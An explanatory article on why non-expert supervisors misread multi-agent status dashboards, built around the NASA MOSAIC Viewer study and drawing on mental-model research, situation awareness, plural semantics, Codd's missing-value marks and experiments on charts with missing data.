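# How non-experts misread the status of multi-agent systems: unfinished tasks and assumed dependencies

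## What a status display shows and what its reader must already know

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more agents that share work, information or resources. An agent is a robot or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a task without step-by-step commands, such as a rover that plans its own route across a crater or a program that compares suppliers' prices and drafts an order. Some roboticists use the term "multi-agent system" only for software, but people who supervise robots use much the same kind of screen as people who supervise programs. This screen, called a status display or dashboard, shows what the agents are doing or have done. Its basic element is the status mark, a symbol such as a tick, a colored dot, or a filled or empty square that shows the state of one task of one agent.

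A person can see every mark on a display clearly and still misunderstand the system's status. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (Bae, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) reports two such errors among people testing a display for a team of robots: reading empty marks as failure, and taking one robot's success as a sign that the others had succeeded too.

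### Three agents on a farm

Suppose a farmer owns two drones and a ground robot. Each drone photographs its half of a field, finds the weeds in the photographs and sends a map of them to the ground robot, which drives out and sprays. At noon the farmer's display looks like this, with a filled circle for each task that an agent has done:

| Agent | Photograph field | Find weeds | Send map |
|---|---|---|---|
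| North drone | ● | ● | ● |
| South drone | ● | ○ | ○ |
| Ground robot | ○ | ○ | ○ |

Each drone has a task chain, a series of tasks it must do in a fixed order, because it must take photographs before it can find weeds in them. The link between two such tasks is a dependency, which means that the result of one affects whether the other can succeed. Bae and colleagues use "chain of tasks" in the same way. In their example, a robot must collect scientific data before the data can be analyzed and transmitted to Earth.

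One agent can also depend on another. The ground robot cannot spray the southern half of the field until the south drone sends a map. The two drones work independently, so the north drone can finish its whole chain of tasks even if the south drone crashes.

The table shows very little of this. The farmer has to know already that the ground robot never takes photographs, so it is an exempt agent for these three tasks, meaning that they do not apply to it, while the drones are eligible agents. The farmer also has to know, or find out, whether the south drone is still searching its photographs or has broken down, since an empty circle looks the same in both cases. Only someone who knows how the drones work can tell that the full row at the top is no evidence about the row beneath it. The person who set the system up knows all this without thinking about it, but a neighbor who minds the farm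 for a week may count five empty circles out of nine and phone for a repair.

Real systems are harder to read than this one, partly because agents can trade work. In the system that Bae and colleagues studied, a robot that needs its processor for science can ask another robot to take over some of its navigation computing. A filled mark then shows that the task is done, but not which robot did it or when. Bae and colleagues write that because agents can share tasks or do them for one another, the effort of understanding the system's state grows quadratically. As a rough illustration, three agents have six possible one-way dependencies among them, and ten agents have ninety.

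### Where the missing knowledge comes from

The farmer has an adequate mental model, which the neighbor lacks. A mental model is a person's working beliefs about a system's parts, what they do and how they affect one another. Much of the modern use of the term in design goes back to *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. Norman distinguishes the system from two representations of it. Designers, teachers and engineers develop a conceptual model, which they intend to be accurate, consistent and complete. Users form a mental model through using the system, and it only has to work well enough.

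Readers' knowledge of a system is often patchy. Norman found most people's understanding of their devices "surprisingly meager". He watched people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators of three designs. On the simplest design, users had to clear the machine before each new problem, and clearing every register took two presses of the CLEAR button. The other two designs did not need clearing. People pressed CLEAR several times on every machine, although they were reasonably experienced with the calculators they were using. Most had used several kinds and mixed up their features, and following one rule for all machines meant they didn't have to remember what each one needed.

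These were informal observations and Norman gives no counts, so they cannot show how common the habit is. But they make it plausible that people bring rules from systems they already know, and prefer one rule that covers many devices to a separate rule for each. A borrowed rule adds only a few keystrokes on a calculator, but on a dashboard it can change what the person believes has happened. Someone who learned on one display that every circle should end up filled may expect the same of the next.

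Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, argues that a designer's knowledge never reaches the user directly. The designer has a Design Model, a conception of how the system works. The user builds a User's Model by interpreting the System Image with the help of prior knowledge. The System Image is everything about the system that the user meets, including the controls, displays, manual, help pages and error messages. If the designer leaves a rule out of the image, the user has to guess it. A rule that appears only in the manual may also be missed, because people do not always read documentation. Norman concludes that most or all of the burden falls on what the system itself presents.

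In the farm example, the Design Model includes the fact that the ground robot takes no photographs. The System Image is a grid of identical circles, which is consistent with the designer's understanding, but a newcomer could not infer that understanding from it.

Norman's refrigerator shows the same gap for dependencies. It had two dials, one labeled for the freezer and one for the fresh food, so a user would naturally assume they were separate controls, but they affected each other. Norman suspected that both compartments shared a single thermostat and cooling mechanism, with one dial setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air. Because the temperature took a day to settle after each change, he learned almost nothing by trial and error. The labels hid a real dependency. A person watching a team of agents can make the opposite mistake and assume a dependency between agents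 that work separately. In both cases the layout shows the parts, and people rely on their own beliefs about how the parts are related.

A mental-model mismatch occurs when those beliefs differ from the system's actual rules in a way that leads to a wrong reading. Bae and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for the errors they saw. The definition requires a wrong reading because everyone's model is incomplete. The farmer may have no idea how the drones recognize a weed and still read the table correctly.

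### Seeing a mark and understanding it

Research on pilots and control-room operators helps identify the step at which a reading goes wrong. Mica Endsley, who gave the first formal definition of situation awareness in 1988, divides it into three levels. Perception, the lowest, is noticing the relevant elements and their current state. Comprehension, the next level, is working out what those elements mean together for the person's goals. Projection, the highest, is anticipating what will happen next. On the farm, perception is noticing three empty circles in the ground robot's row. Comprehension is knowing that they are empty because the tasks do not apply. Projection is expecting the robot to start on the southern half once the second map arrives.

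In Norman's similarly structured 1986 account, people get from a display to a judgment about it by perceiving the system's state, interpreting it and comparing the interpretation with their goals. Norman warns that these stages are approximations and that real activity does not divide so cleanly.

Both recorded errors occur at the level of comprehension. The neighbor who phones for a repair has seen the circles correctly, so larger circles in a brighter color would only make the same wrong conclusion easier to reach. A mistake at this level also leads to wrong predictions, since someone who thinks the ground robot has failed will not expect it to spray.

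People who misread one agent's success correctly see that the agent has finished but misunderstand what this implies for the rest. Someone who believes that the agents succeed or fail together has little reason to check the other rows, and so can miss statuses that are clearly marked. To an observer, this may look like simple carelessness.

Critics of situation awareness have complained that it invites circular explanations, in which people blame an operator's bad response on lost awareness, then treat that response as the evidence that awareness was lost. The complaint also applies to calling an error a failure of comprehension, which identifies where the error occurred but not why. Explaining the error requires separate evidence, such as a record of what the person was thinking while looking at the screen. Bae and colleagues had such evidence because they asked their participants to think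 aloud.

### Who counts as a non-expert

The participants in the NASA study were professional roboticists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, yet some of them misread the robot team's display. Members of the core team behind the scheduling software knew that the tasks with unfilled marks were not required. Some of their colleagues from outside that team saw the same marks and concluded that a robot had failed. Bae and colleagues had refined the display with users for nearly a year, but they found this problem only when they tested people outside the core team.

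A non-expert reader is someone who does not know the task rules of the system on display, whatever their general technical skill. A person may understand the work (what a weed map is for) and the symbols (a filled circle means done) and still not know which agents must do which tasks, or which results depend on which. Knowing these rules for one system does not make someone an expert reader of another. An engineer with fifteen years in robotics is a non-expert when reading the display of an unfamiliar scheduler. A clerk who has run the same four software agents every day since spring may read their dashboard without mistakes.

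This knowledge also needs upkeep. Norman observed that people forget the details of a system they have not used for some time. The system can also change, and an update that gives an agent a new duty makes a previously correct reading of the display wrong.

### Who reads these displays in 2026

Robot operators are still the clearest case. *MOSAIC* (2026), which is unrelated to NASA's scheduler of the same name, describes a control station with six screens for one main operator. The operator relies mainly on a three-dimensional map showing each robot's current configuration, but also has video from the robots' front cameras and a separate screen for each robot with details such as battery and motor states. At another station, science operators study what the robots have gathered and choose what to measure next. These people have specialized jobs and work with a known team of machines.

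The newer audience is much larger and less prepared. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries and found that the use of AI agents at work had risen sharply in a year (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). Most organizations still limited what the agents could do unsupervised, so a person still had to check on them. The supervisors are not all programmers. *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that gives office staff software agents with defined jobs, including project management, recruitment and data work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title describes the experience at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that 80 percent of delays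 in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a human. A person wondering what went wrong with a stopped agent may therefore be the one it is waiting for.

In *From Conversation to Orchestration*, Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe what people without technical training have to do differently when they move from a single chatbot to a team of agents. A chatbot user gives an instruction, reads the answer and corrects it, while the user of a team becomes what they call a "composer", who sets high-level goals and delegates them. In the arrangement they examine most closely, a supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks, passes these to specialized agents and reports back. The user then has to follow both the outcomes and the interactions between agents that produced them.

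In an example from the paper, a person sells goods online through several agents. The pricing agent misreads a competitor's discount and lowers the prices by mistake. A negotiating agent, with no information about the mistake, offers current buyers even steeper discounts, and a sales agent starts advertising the underpriced goods. A display with one mark per task could show all three jobs as done. To see that the same mistake affected all three, the seller would need to know that the negotiating and sales agents act on the pricing agent's prices.

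Schömbs and colleagues argue that such a user may need to hold mental models of each agent (its role, tasks and tools), overlapping models of the groups that agents form, and a model of the whole system and how its members act together. The farmer needs smaller versions of these models, covering details such as the ground robot's duties and how maps reach it. One product they review, CrewAI Studio, lets people assemble a team of agents without writing code and gives each task a status they can track, but it shows the running record of the work as plain text. Other systems give the user a single chat window, which may offer no sign that several agents are working in parallel. Agents may also create further agents without the user's knowledge, leaving the user's model incomplete. This argument is based on existing tools and invented scenarios, and Schömbs and colleagues note that controlled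 studies of how people use such systems are still scarce.

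## The NASA study that recorded both errors

Bae and colleagues came across both errors while testing MOSAIC Viewer, a debugging tool they presented in October 2020 at IEEE VIS, a data visualization conference. The tool helps operators work out why robots that should be cooperating no longer agree on who does what. Each robot keeps a worldview, which is a record of its own state and its information about the others. When a weak radio link leaves one robot's worldview out of date, that robot plans from different data than its teammates. A task may then go undone because each robot's plan assigns it to another, or two robots may both do it.

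An operator who opens this display is therefore often looking for undone tasks, and an empty mark may signal a real problem. To tell whether it does, the operator has to know the rules of MOSAIC, the software that divides the work among the robots.

### How MOSAIC shares out the work

*Multi-Robot On-site Shared Analytics Information and Computing* (Vander Hook, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheduler in detail. Rossi and Vander Hook were also on the five-person team that studied the display.

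MOSAIC treats some tasks as required and others as optional. Every required task has to be in the schedule. Each optional task carries a reward, and the scheduler can aim to collect as much reward as possible once the required work has its place. Vander Hook and colleagues write the rule for required tasks as an equation:

Σᵢ Σₖ X(i, T, k) = 1, for every required task T

Here X(i, T, k) is 1 if agent i starts task T at time step k, and 0 otherwise. The sum over all agents and time steps must equal 1, so one agent does the task once, and it does not matter which. For an optional task, the sum may be 0 or 1, so a schedule that leaves the task out is still correct.

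Vander Hook and colleagues tried the scheduler outdoors with small computers standing in for rovers. People carried the computers about, and the science tasks were simulations that only took up time in the schedule. Each simulated rover had two task chains:

| Task | Status | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Take an image of the terrain | Required | Only the rover itself |
| Work out the rover's position from the image | Required | Any agent |
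| Plan a path | Required | Any agent |
| Issue the drive command | Required | Only the rover itself |
| Collect a sample | Optional, reward 5 | Only a rover inside a science zone |
| Analyze the sample | Optional, reward 10 | Any agent |
| Store the results | Optional, reward 20 | Only the base station |

Tasks that any agent can do are relocatable, meaning the scheduler may move them to a different machine. A rover in a science zone could do up to three times as much science as it could alone if neighbors outside the zone took over its positioning and path planning. The neighbors would meanwhile do no sampling because they were outside the zone.

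The base station in this test was a stationary desktop computer with about ten times the computing power of a rover. It had no required tasks, but it was still a working member of the team because it stored the rovers' results and could take over some of their calculations. NASA has planned a similar real mission, called CADRE. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) describes CADRE as a team of four agents: three rovers and a static base station that relays messages to Earth and helps with computing. NASA was still planning to send the rovers in September 2026, according to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026).

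Each agent can request its own copy of the plan, so no central computer has to hand out the schedule. In the outdoor test, the agents worked in 45-second cycles, exchanging information about their states for 5 seconds, planning for 10 and carrying out the plan for 30. The copies they requested all matched because the agents supplied the same information to a solver that always takes the same steps. If the exchange fails, the copies may differ, and Bae and colleagues built MOSAIC Viewer to expose that fault.

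Under these rules, an empty mark means different things in different rows. Vander Hook and colleagues assume that every robot can do all its own required tasks without help, so a navigation task missing from a robot's row deserves attention. A missing science task may mean only that the robot was outside a science zone or had no spare time. An empty navigation mark in the base station's row carries no information.

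### The display and the test

In the scenarios Bae and colleagues showed participants, nine of the ten agents were robots and the tenth was a base station. Navigation was mandatory for the robots and science was optional. The base station was exempt from both. MOSAIC Viewer shows navigation tasks as squares and science tasks as triangles, filled if the task is done and empty if not. The base station also has squares, which are always empty.

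The display also summarizes progress as fractions, but only for the science tasks. Users have to judge how navigation went by looking along the squares. A timeline shows which agent runs each task and when. Users can toggle parts of the display and highlight a task chain to follow it.

Twelve roboticists from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory trained on the display until they were comfortable with it, then worked through three scenarios and answered questions numbered Q1 to Q4. Both recorded errors were in answers to Q2 and Q3, which dealt with whether the navigation and science tasks were done. Participants thought aloud as they worked, so Bae and colleagues also had the reasons behind their answers.

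The study had no second interface for comparison. Bae and colleagues conclude that MOSAIC Viewer is faster and easier to use than the roboticists' current approaches, but this has to rest on the participants' own sense of how they usually work. The missing comparison is a more serious problem for interpreting the two errors. Someone reading the same schedules in a plain text log might have made the same mistakes, fewer, or different ones, so the study cannot show how much the squares contributed to the errors and how much the rules behind them did.

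### The base station's empty squares

Two participants, P7 and P9, answered "no" to the navigation question in all three scenarios. Both gave the base station's empty squares as their reason. The right answer was "yes".

P7 and P9 seem to have checked whether every agent had a full set of squares. MOSAIC's rule is that every required task must have an agent to do it. If all ten agents had the same duties, the two checks would always give the same result, and a reader could safely use the simpler one. But the results differ when the team includes an exempt agent. The base station owns no required task T, so the equation above does not apply to it.

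The error therefore concerns a task that never applied to the agent, rather than one the agent had started but not finished. A reader who mistakes unfinished work for failure needs to learn to wait, but waiting would not have helped P7 and P9, because the base station's squares were never going to fill. Their case shows how people can misread exemption, but it is at best weak evidence about how they read work in progress.

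The six wrong answers came from two people who each applied one rule three times, so they are weaker evidence than six independent errors would be. The repetition does show that the rule was stable, and that these were not lapses of attention that a second look would have corrected. Each new scenario showed the same row of empty squares, which looked like fresh confirmation to someone who held the rule.

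### Agent 3's finished chain

On the science tasks, P4 made the other error. Agent 3 had finished its science chain, and P4 concluded that the other agents had finished theirs, reasoning that the agents work "in tandem". But not all of them had finished. Agent 5's chain, for example, had stopped before it was complete.

P4 was right that the agents cooperate, but in MOSAIC they do so by lending computing time, which can make the robots' results less alike. In the outdoor test, one rover was able to collect three samples because its neighbors did its path planning, while a neighbor outside the science zone collected none. Science is also optional, so the scheduler does not have to complete the chain for every robot. Agent 3's filled triangles showed only that its own chain was complete, so P4 had to check the other agents separately.

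The display made that fairly easy, because its summary fractions covered exactly these tasks and each agent had its own triangles. P7 and P9 had no summary of navigation to correct them, but P4 reached a wrong conclusion about the one kind of work the display summarized. Missing information on the screen probably doesn't explain P4's error.

### Fewer clicks, same mistakes

Bae and colleagues also tracked how people used the display's interactive features. Eight participants used toggling in the first scenario, three in the second and none in the third. The number who highlighted task chains fell from seven to three.

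The drop in clicking does not measure understanding, because people stop checking both when they have understood the system and when they have settled on a mistaken rule. Fewer clicks can be a good sign, since people often explore a new tool at first and then use only the parts they need. Some of the twelve participants may well have become quicker this way, but P7 and P9 were as wrong in the last scenario as in the first.

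The totals do not link each person's clicks to that person's answers, so we cannot conclude that P7 and P9 went wrong because they stopped exploring. More clicking might not have helped them. Toggling and highlighting help a reader find tasks and follow the links between them, but P7 and P9 had already found the squares in question and did not know that the squares did not apply.

### What twelve people can show

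Bae and colleagues list which participants belonged to the core team behind the scheduling software. There were five (P1, P2, P5, P8 and P12), and none of them erred in the cases described. Of the seven others, three did. This pattern fits the idea that the errors come from not knowing the task rules, and with a larger sample it would be strong support. With twelve people the uncertainty is very wide, as 95 percent confidence intervals make clear:

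| Group or error | Participants | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either error, outside the core team | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16–75% |
| Either error, core team | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0–43% |
| Counted the base station's empty squares against navigation | 2 of 12 | 17% | 5–45% |
| Took one agent's success as a sign of the others' | 1 of 12 | 8% | 1–35% |

These intervals use the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 10 to 82 percent for the outsiders and 0 to 52 percent for the core team. The two ranges overlap heavily under either method, so the true error rate could be 30 percent in both groups.

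Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap as lopsided as the one observed would occur if team membership made no difference. There are 220 ways for three errors to fall on three of twelve people, and in 35 of them all three are outsiders, a chance of about 16 percent. The usual two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are no more likely than this one. Those are the 10 ways in which all three errors fall on core members, which brings the total to 45 out of 220 (p = 0.20), or about one time in five.

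Outsiders made all three errors, which is already the most extreme result that three errors could give in the expected direction. For p to drop below the conventional 0.05, at least five of the seven outsiders would have had to err, with the core team still at zero. The high p-value is therefore not evidence that knowledge of the rules is unimportant. The study was too small to test that question, and Bae and colleagues, who call their evaluation qualitative, did not design it to.

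The count of three people who made errors may also be too low. Bae and colleagues describe particular errors to illustrate a problem, and do not report whether each participant answered each question correctly. One unreported error by a core member would raise p from 0.20 to 0.58.

Team membership may not be the right way to divide the participants. Two of the outsiders who made neither error, P3 and P6, had taken part in the earlier formative study, in which Bae and colleagues worked out with roboticists what the display needed to do. P4, P7 and P9 had not. If only people with neither connection count as newcomers, three of the five newcomers erred and none of the other seven people did, and the same test gives p = 0.045. That p-value means little, because this grouping was chosen after seeing who erred. Still, the grouping raises the possibility that a few conversations about the display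 protect a reader as well as years of work on the scheduler. Readers might learn the task rules from those conversations, or just what the designers meant by an empty square.

Even the intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the twelve participants were a random sample from a larger group of readers. All twelve were roboticists at one laboratory, reading a display that colleagues there had helped build. An office worker supervising software agents might do worse for lack of technical background, or better if the agents' duties are simpler.

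The think-aloud reports are stronger evidence. One clear case is enough to show that an error can happen, and here two trained professionals gave the same mistaken reason regardless of the scenario in front of them. Only P4's report supports the claim that readers generalize from one agent's success to the rest. It shows that the inference is possible, but one person is too few to establish whether it is common.

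### Could the questions have caused the answers?

Bae and colleagues do not give the exact wording of Q2 and Q3, which could matter for P7 and P9. If the question was "Have all the agents done their navigation tasks?", a careful, literal person might answer "no" because the base station is an agent and its squares were empty. That person would have misunderstood only what the questioner meant.

This defense fails if the question was instead whether any agent had done its navigation. Nine robots had, so "no" would be wrong on any reading.

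The most likely wording is perhaps a plain plural without "all" or "any", such as "Have the agents navigated?" In *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity in Plural Definite Descriptions*, Tieu, Križ and Chemla (2019) tested how people judge such plurals when they are true of only some of the objects. They showed 22 French-speaking adults pictures of four objects, such as two red hearts and two yellow ones, and asked them to judge both "The hearts are red" and "The hearts are not red". Sixteen adults mostly rejected both sentences. The other six mostly rejected the positive sentence and accepted the negative one. None responded as if "the hearts" meant "at least some of the hearts".

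So P7 and P9 probably would not have understood a plain plural as a question about any agent. If they believed that the base station was supposed to navigate, "no" was a natural reply. The comparison is loose because two of the four hearts were the wrong color, while only one agent in ten had empty squares, and people may tolerate a single exception more easily.

Speakers tolerate exceptions under certain conditions. *Interpreting plural predication* (Križ and Spector, 2020) gives the example of Mary, who has a list of books to read for an exam, one of which would not do much to help her pass. If she reads all the others, speakers can still say "Mary read the books on her list." Adding "all" removes this tolerance, so "Mary read all the books on her list" is false.

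The base station is like the unhelpful book. A core team member who is asked "Have the agents navigated?" can ignore it because it doesn't affect whether navigation succeeded, but only someone who already knows that the base station is exempt can make this exception. With a plain plural, then, the wording and the missing knowledge are compatible explanations of the result. Someone who knows the task rules would answer "yes" and someone who doesn't would answer "no", and both would be using the language normally.

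If the question included the word "all", its wording could explain more of the answers, since it would invite a literal "no" even from someone who suspected that the base station was a special case. It would not explain why the five core members did not give the same literal answer, although they may have guessed what their colleagues wanted to know. It also would not explain the mismatch that Bae and colleagues describe in the participants' mental models, in which unfilled marks stood for failure, because a person can truthfully say that not all ten agents navigated and still know that nothing has gone wrong.

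P4's error is harder to attribute to wording. If the science question had been about any agent, Agent 3's finished chain would have been enough to answer it, and P4 would not have needed to mention the others. Instead, P4 argued that the agents work in tandem. That argument only makes sense as an answer to a question about the whole team, and it would be unsound however the question was phrased.

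## How an empty mark comes to be read as failure

An empty square on MOSAIC Viewer means an agent has not completed a task. P7 and P9 took it to mean that the agent had failed, but a task can be incomplete for many reasons, most of which require no repair.

### Eight states and two symbols

On the farm, a task could be in any of these states:

| State | Example | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The ground robot never photographs the field | ○ |
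| Not started | The south drone is still on its charging pad | ○ |
| Waiting | The south drone's map is ready, but the ground robot is busy receiving the other one | ○ |
| Running | The south drone is searching its photographs for weeds | ○ |
| Blocked | A hill cuts the radio link, so the south drone cannot send its map | ○ |
| Failed | The south drone's camera broke and it gave up | ○ |
| Unknown | The display has had no report from the south drone for an hour | ○ |
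| Done | The north drone has sent its map | ● |

A waiting task will start by itself when its turn comes, while a blocked task can't proceed until an obstacle is gone. "Unknown" means that the display lacks current information about the task, which a silent drone may have finished long ago.

A filled circle marks one of the eight states, and an empty circle marks the other seven. Readers can't tell from an empty circle alone which of the seven applies, so they have to choose using other knowledge.

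The empty marks in one MOSAIC schedule had three different meanings. Bae and colleagues describe a run in which only four of the ten agents could do science. The display has three science triangles per agent, 30 in total, and five were filled. Agent 3 had completed all three of its tasks. Agent 5 had completed two, but the robot that analyzed its data had too weak a radio link to pass the results on in time. Agents 1 and 6 had half-charged batteries, worked slowly and spent all their time on navigation. Of the 25 empty triangles, one stood for a blocked task, six for tasks that never started, 18 for tasks that did not apply, and none for a broken robot.

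The fractions at the top of that display count only eligible agents, giving two out of four for collecting and analyzing the data and one out of four for the last step. The designers therefore accounted for the exemptions in the science summary, but the rows of shapes include all ten agents without marking which are exempt.

### Two questions about thirty squares

The navigation squares have no such summary. Each agent has three, which makes 30, and 27 are filled. Whether that is a complete success depends on which of two statements the reader checks:

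- All agents finished: for every agent a and task t, Done(a, t).
- All agents that had to finish did: for every agent a and task t, if Applies(a, t), then Done(a, t).

The first statement is false because the base station has three empty squares. The second is true because the tasks do not apply to the base station, and in standard logic an "if" statement holds whenever its condition is false. Scoring by the first statement gives 27 out of 30, or 90 percent, while scoring by the second gives 27 out of 27.

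Anyone can see from the display whether a task is done. To tell whether an unfinished task is a failure, the reader also needs to know which tasks apply to which agents, and the squares do not show that. Even a written rule may leave it out. Bae and colleagues introduce navigation tasks with the words "all agents must perform them" and mention the base station's exemption two paragraphs later. Someone who had learned only those words would have good reason to see a failure in the base station's row.

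A reader who checks the first statement will answer "no" on every run, even when everything went well. If a rover broke down one day, that reader would give the same "no" as the day before, and a colleague relying on it would learn nothing.

### What the reader's beliefs contribute

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much of the conclusion comes from the reader. For any state s:

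P(s | empty) = P(empty | s) × P(s) / P(empty)

P(s) is the probability the reader gave state s before looking. P(empty | s) is the probability of an empty mark if the task is in state s, which is 0 for "done" and 1 for the other seven states. For those seven, the formula reduces to P(s) / (1 − P(done)). An empty mark therefore rules out "done" but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other states. If the reader thought exemption was twice as likely as failure before looking, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

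Suppose two people look at the first task in an agent's chain. (The later tasks depend on it, so their empty marks add little.) The first reader knows that one agent in ten is exempt, but not which one. The second has never heard of exemptions and otherwise holds the same beliefs. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| State | Cases per 1,000 | First reader, after an empty mark | Second reader, after an empty mark |
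|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Not started, waiting or running | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| Blocked or unknown | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Failed | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| Done | 800 | 0% | 0% |

The first reader counts all 200 cases in which the mark would be empty and estimates the chance of failure at 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. The second reader doesn't consider exemption, so counts only 100 cases and estimates 40 percent. If the second reader also assumes that the time for the work is over, the tasks in the second row drop out and the estimate rises to 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. A reader who believes that a task can only be done or failed estimates 100 percent. Someone who knows that this agent is exempt estimates zero.

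Each of these readers reasons correctly from what they believe, so thinking harder would not help them much. More of the same evidence might help, if they allow for exemption at all. Suppose a reader starts by giving an agent a 1 percent chance of being exempt. In the table, an eligible agent shows an empty mark in 100 cases out of 900, or one in nine, while an exempt agent always shows one. Each empty mark in a new, independent run therefore multiplies the odds of exemption by nine. The probability rises to 8 percent after one run, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three.

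A reader who starts at zero stays there, because nine times zero is zero. That may be why P7 and P9 never changed their answers. Or they may have imagined the same broken base station in every run, in which case the runs would not be independent.

Readers can also look for a pattern in the gaps. *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, lists three patterns that analysts look for: how much is missing, which items are missing together, and whether the gaps depend on some other recorded value. On the MOSAIC display, the missing navigation marks all belong to the base station, the only agent that is not a robot. This suggests that the marks are missing by rule, although a breakdown of the base station would leave the same pattern.

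Treating an empty mark as a failure can still be a sensible precaution. If a repair visit costs the farmer $100 and an unnoticed breakdown costs $1,000, the visit is worth paying for whenever the chance of failure is above 10 percent, as it is for both readers in the table. But a farmer can order a repair visit without believing that anything is broken, and the NASA participants were asked what had happened.

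### Codd's two kinds of missing value

Database designers have long faced the same problem with blank cells in tables. Edgar F. Codd, who invented the relational model that most business databases use, split missing information into two kinds, which he named in the title of *More commentary on missing information in relational databases (applicable and inapplicable information)* (1987). *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990) sets out how a database should handle both kinds.

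Codd puts an A-mark in a cell whose value is missing but applicable, meaning that the property exists but nobody has recorded it yet, as with an employee's date of birth. He puts an I-mark in a cell whose value is inapplicable because the property does not exist for that item, as with the name of an unmarried employee's spouse. He describes the first kind of value as unknown and the second as unknowable. Anyone who may edit the column can replace an A-mark once the value is known, but replacing an I-mark takes special permission because it changes what kind of case the row describes.

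Suppose MOSAIC had a column for the time at which each agent finished navigating. A rover still on its way would have an A-mark there, and the base station would have an I-mark. The empty square stands for both. Codd's distinction separates exempt agents from all others, which is what P7 and P9 needed, but it does not separate a running task from a failed one, since a finishing time applies to both.

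Codd also considers what happens when people enter zero to avoid an I-mark. A company might record a commission of zero for staff who are not entitled to one, which makes them indistinguishable from salespeople who have sold nothing. The zeros also distort averages. If nine salespeople have each earned $1,000 and the tenth employee is an engineer, the average commission is $900, though everyone entitled to a commission earned $1,000. This is the same mistake as scoring the navigation squares at 90 percent. With an I-mark in the engineer's cell, the calculation would return an I-mark instead of a number, which Codd expected to "alert the user to his or her folly".

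He extended the idea to yes-or-no questions by adding two truth values to "true" and "false", one for each kind of missing information. His system treats a question about all the agents as a series of statements joined by "and". "True and inapplicable" gives "inapplicable", while "false and anything" gives "false". Asked whether all ten agents have navigated, such a database would combine nine trues with one inapplicable and return "inapplicable", a sign that the user needs to reword the question. If a rover had not finished, the answer would be "false". The answers would therefore distinguish a good run from a bad one, unlike those of a reader who always says "no".

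Codd admitted that this part of his model had a weaker theoretical foundation than the rest. One flaw is that the database can return "unknown" for statements that must be true. If someone's birth year is missing, the system cannot confirm the statement "this person was born before, in or after 1940."

Industry did not adopt the split. Celko explains in *Missing Data in SQL* that standard SQL, the usual language for querying relational databases, has a single token for missing values, called NULL. It covers both the eye color of a man in sunglasses, which is unknown, and the eye color of a car, which doesn't apply. Chris Date, another leading writer on relational databases, wanted no general token at all. Because SQL has only NULL, a dashboard that takes its data from an SQL database may receive the same token for an exempt agent and a late report, unless someone has stored the reason separately.

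Splitting NULL in two might not have solved the practical problems. Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues surveyed database practitioners for *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (2022) and concluded that the practitioners' difficulties with NULL could not be reduced to a single issue. The researchers also judged that much of the theoretical work on NULL had limited practical relevance.

### How people read gaps in charts

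Experiments on charts with missing data give some idea of how readers respond to an absence. In the largest described here, *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) showed 303 people recruited online line graphs and bar charts of tweets per minute over an hour. Each chart had 60 values, and the researchers removed none, 10, 20 or 30 percent of them at random. They estimated the missing values in one of three ways and displayed them in one of seven styles, which included leaving them blank. Participants judged which half-hour had the higher average or the greater rate of change, and rated the data from 1 to 7.

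Bar charts are the closest parallel to an empty square, because a missing bar looks exactly like a bar of height zero. When people compared averages on bar charts, the results included these:

| How the missing bars appeared | Rated quality of the data | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bars with error bars | 4.82 | 81.5% |
| Bars in a different color | 4.71 | 83.2% |
| Dashed outlines | 4.32 | 75.4% |
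| Nothing drawn | 3.60 | 76.4% |

The same share of the data was missing in every row, so the ratings differ because of how the charts were drawn. Visible gaps lowered people's opinion of the data as a whole. This fits the idea that readers treat a blank as a sign that something is wrong, but the low rating may also have been fair, because the data was incomplete. Song and Szafir warn that neatly drawn estimates could keep people's opinion of the data high while its quality falls.

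The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The drawing style made a significant difference only for averages on bar charts. People comparing averages on line graphs got 71 percent right when the gaps were filled with zeros, against 81 percent when they were filled with estimates that followed the neighboring values. For rates of change on bar charts, zeros gave slightly better results (64 against 60 percent).

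Gaps do not always alarm readers. In an older experiment that Song and Szafir describe, Eaton and colleagues drew missing points on line graphs as zeros, as gapped circles or not at all. People interpreted the graphs confidently even when critical data were missing.

Hayeong Song returned to the question with other colleagues in a smaller study, *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2021), in which 18 people chose a portfolio from 81 stocks, some with missing figures. For nine of them, the chart left out any stock that lacked a figure it needed and showed only how many stocks were left out. Six of these nine had trouble working out which stocks and figures were missing, and all nine found it hard to compare incomplete stocks with others. The other nine saw estimates with error bars for the missing figures. They kept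 more closely to their original plans and reported more confidence. The two groups did not differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the task. A dashboard that reports "27 of 30" has the same weakness as the first group's chart, because it shows how many items are missing but not which ones.

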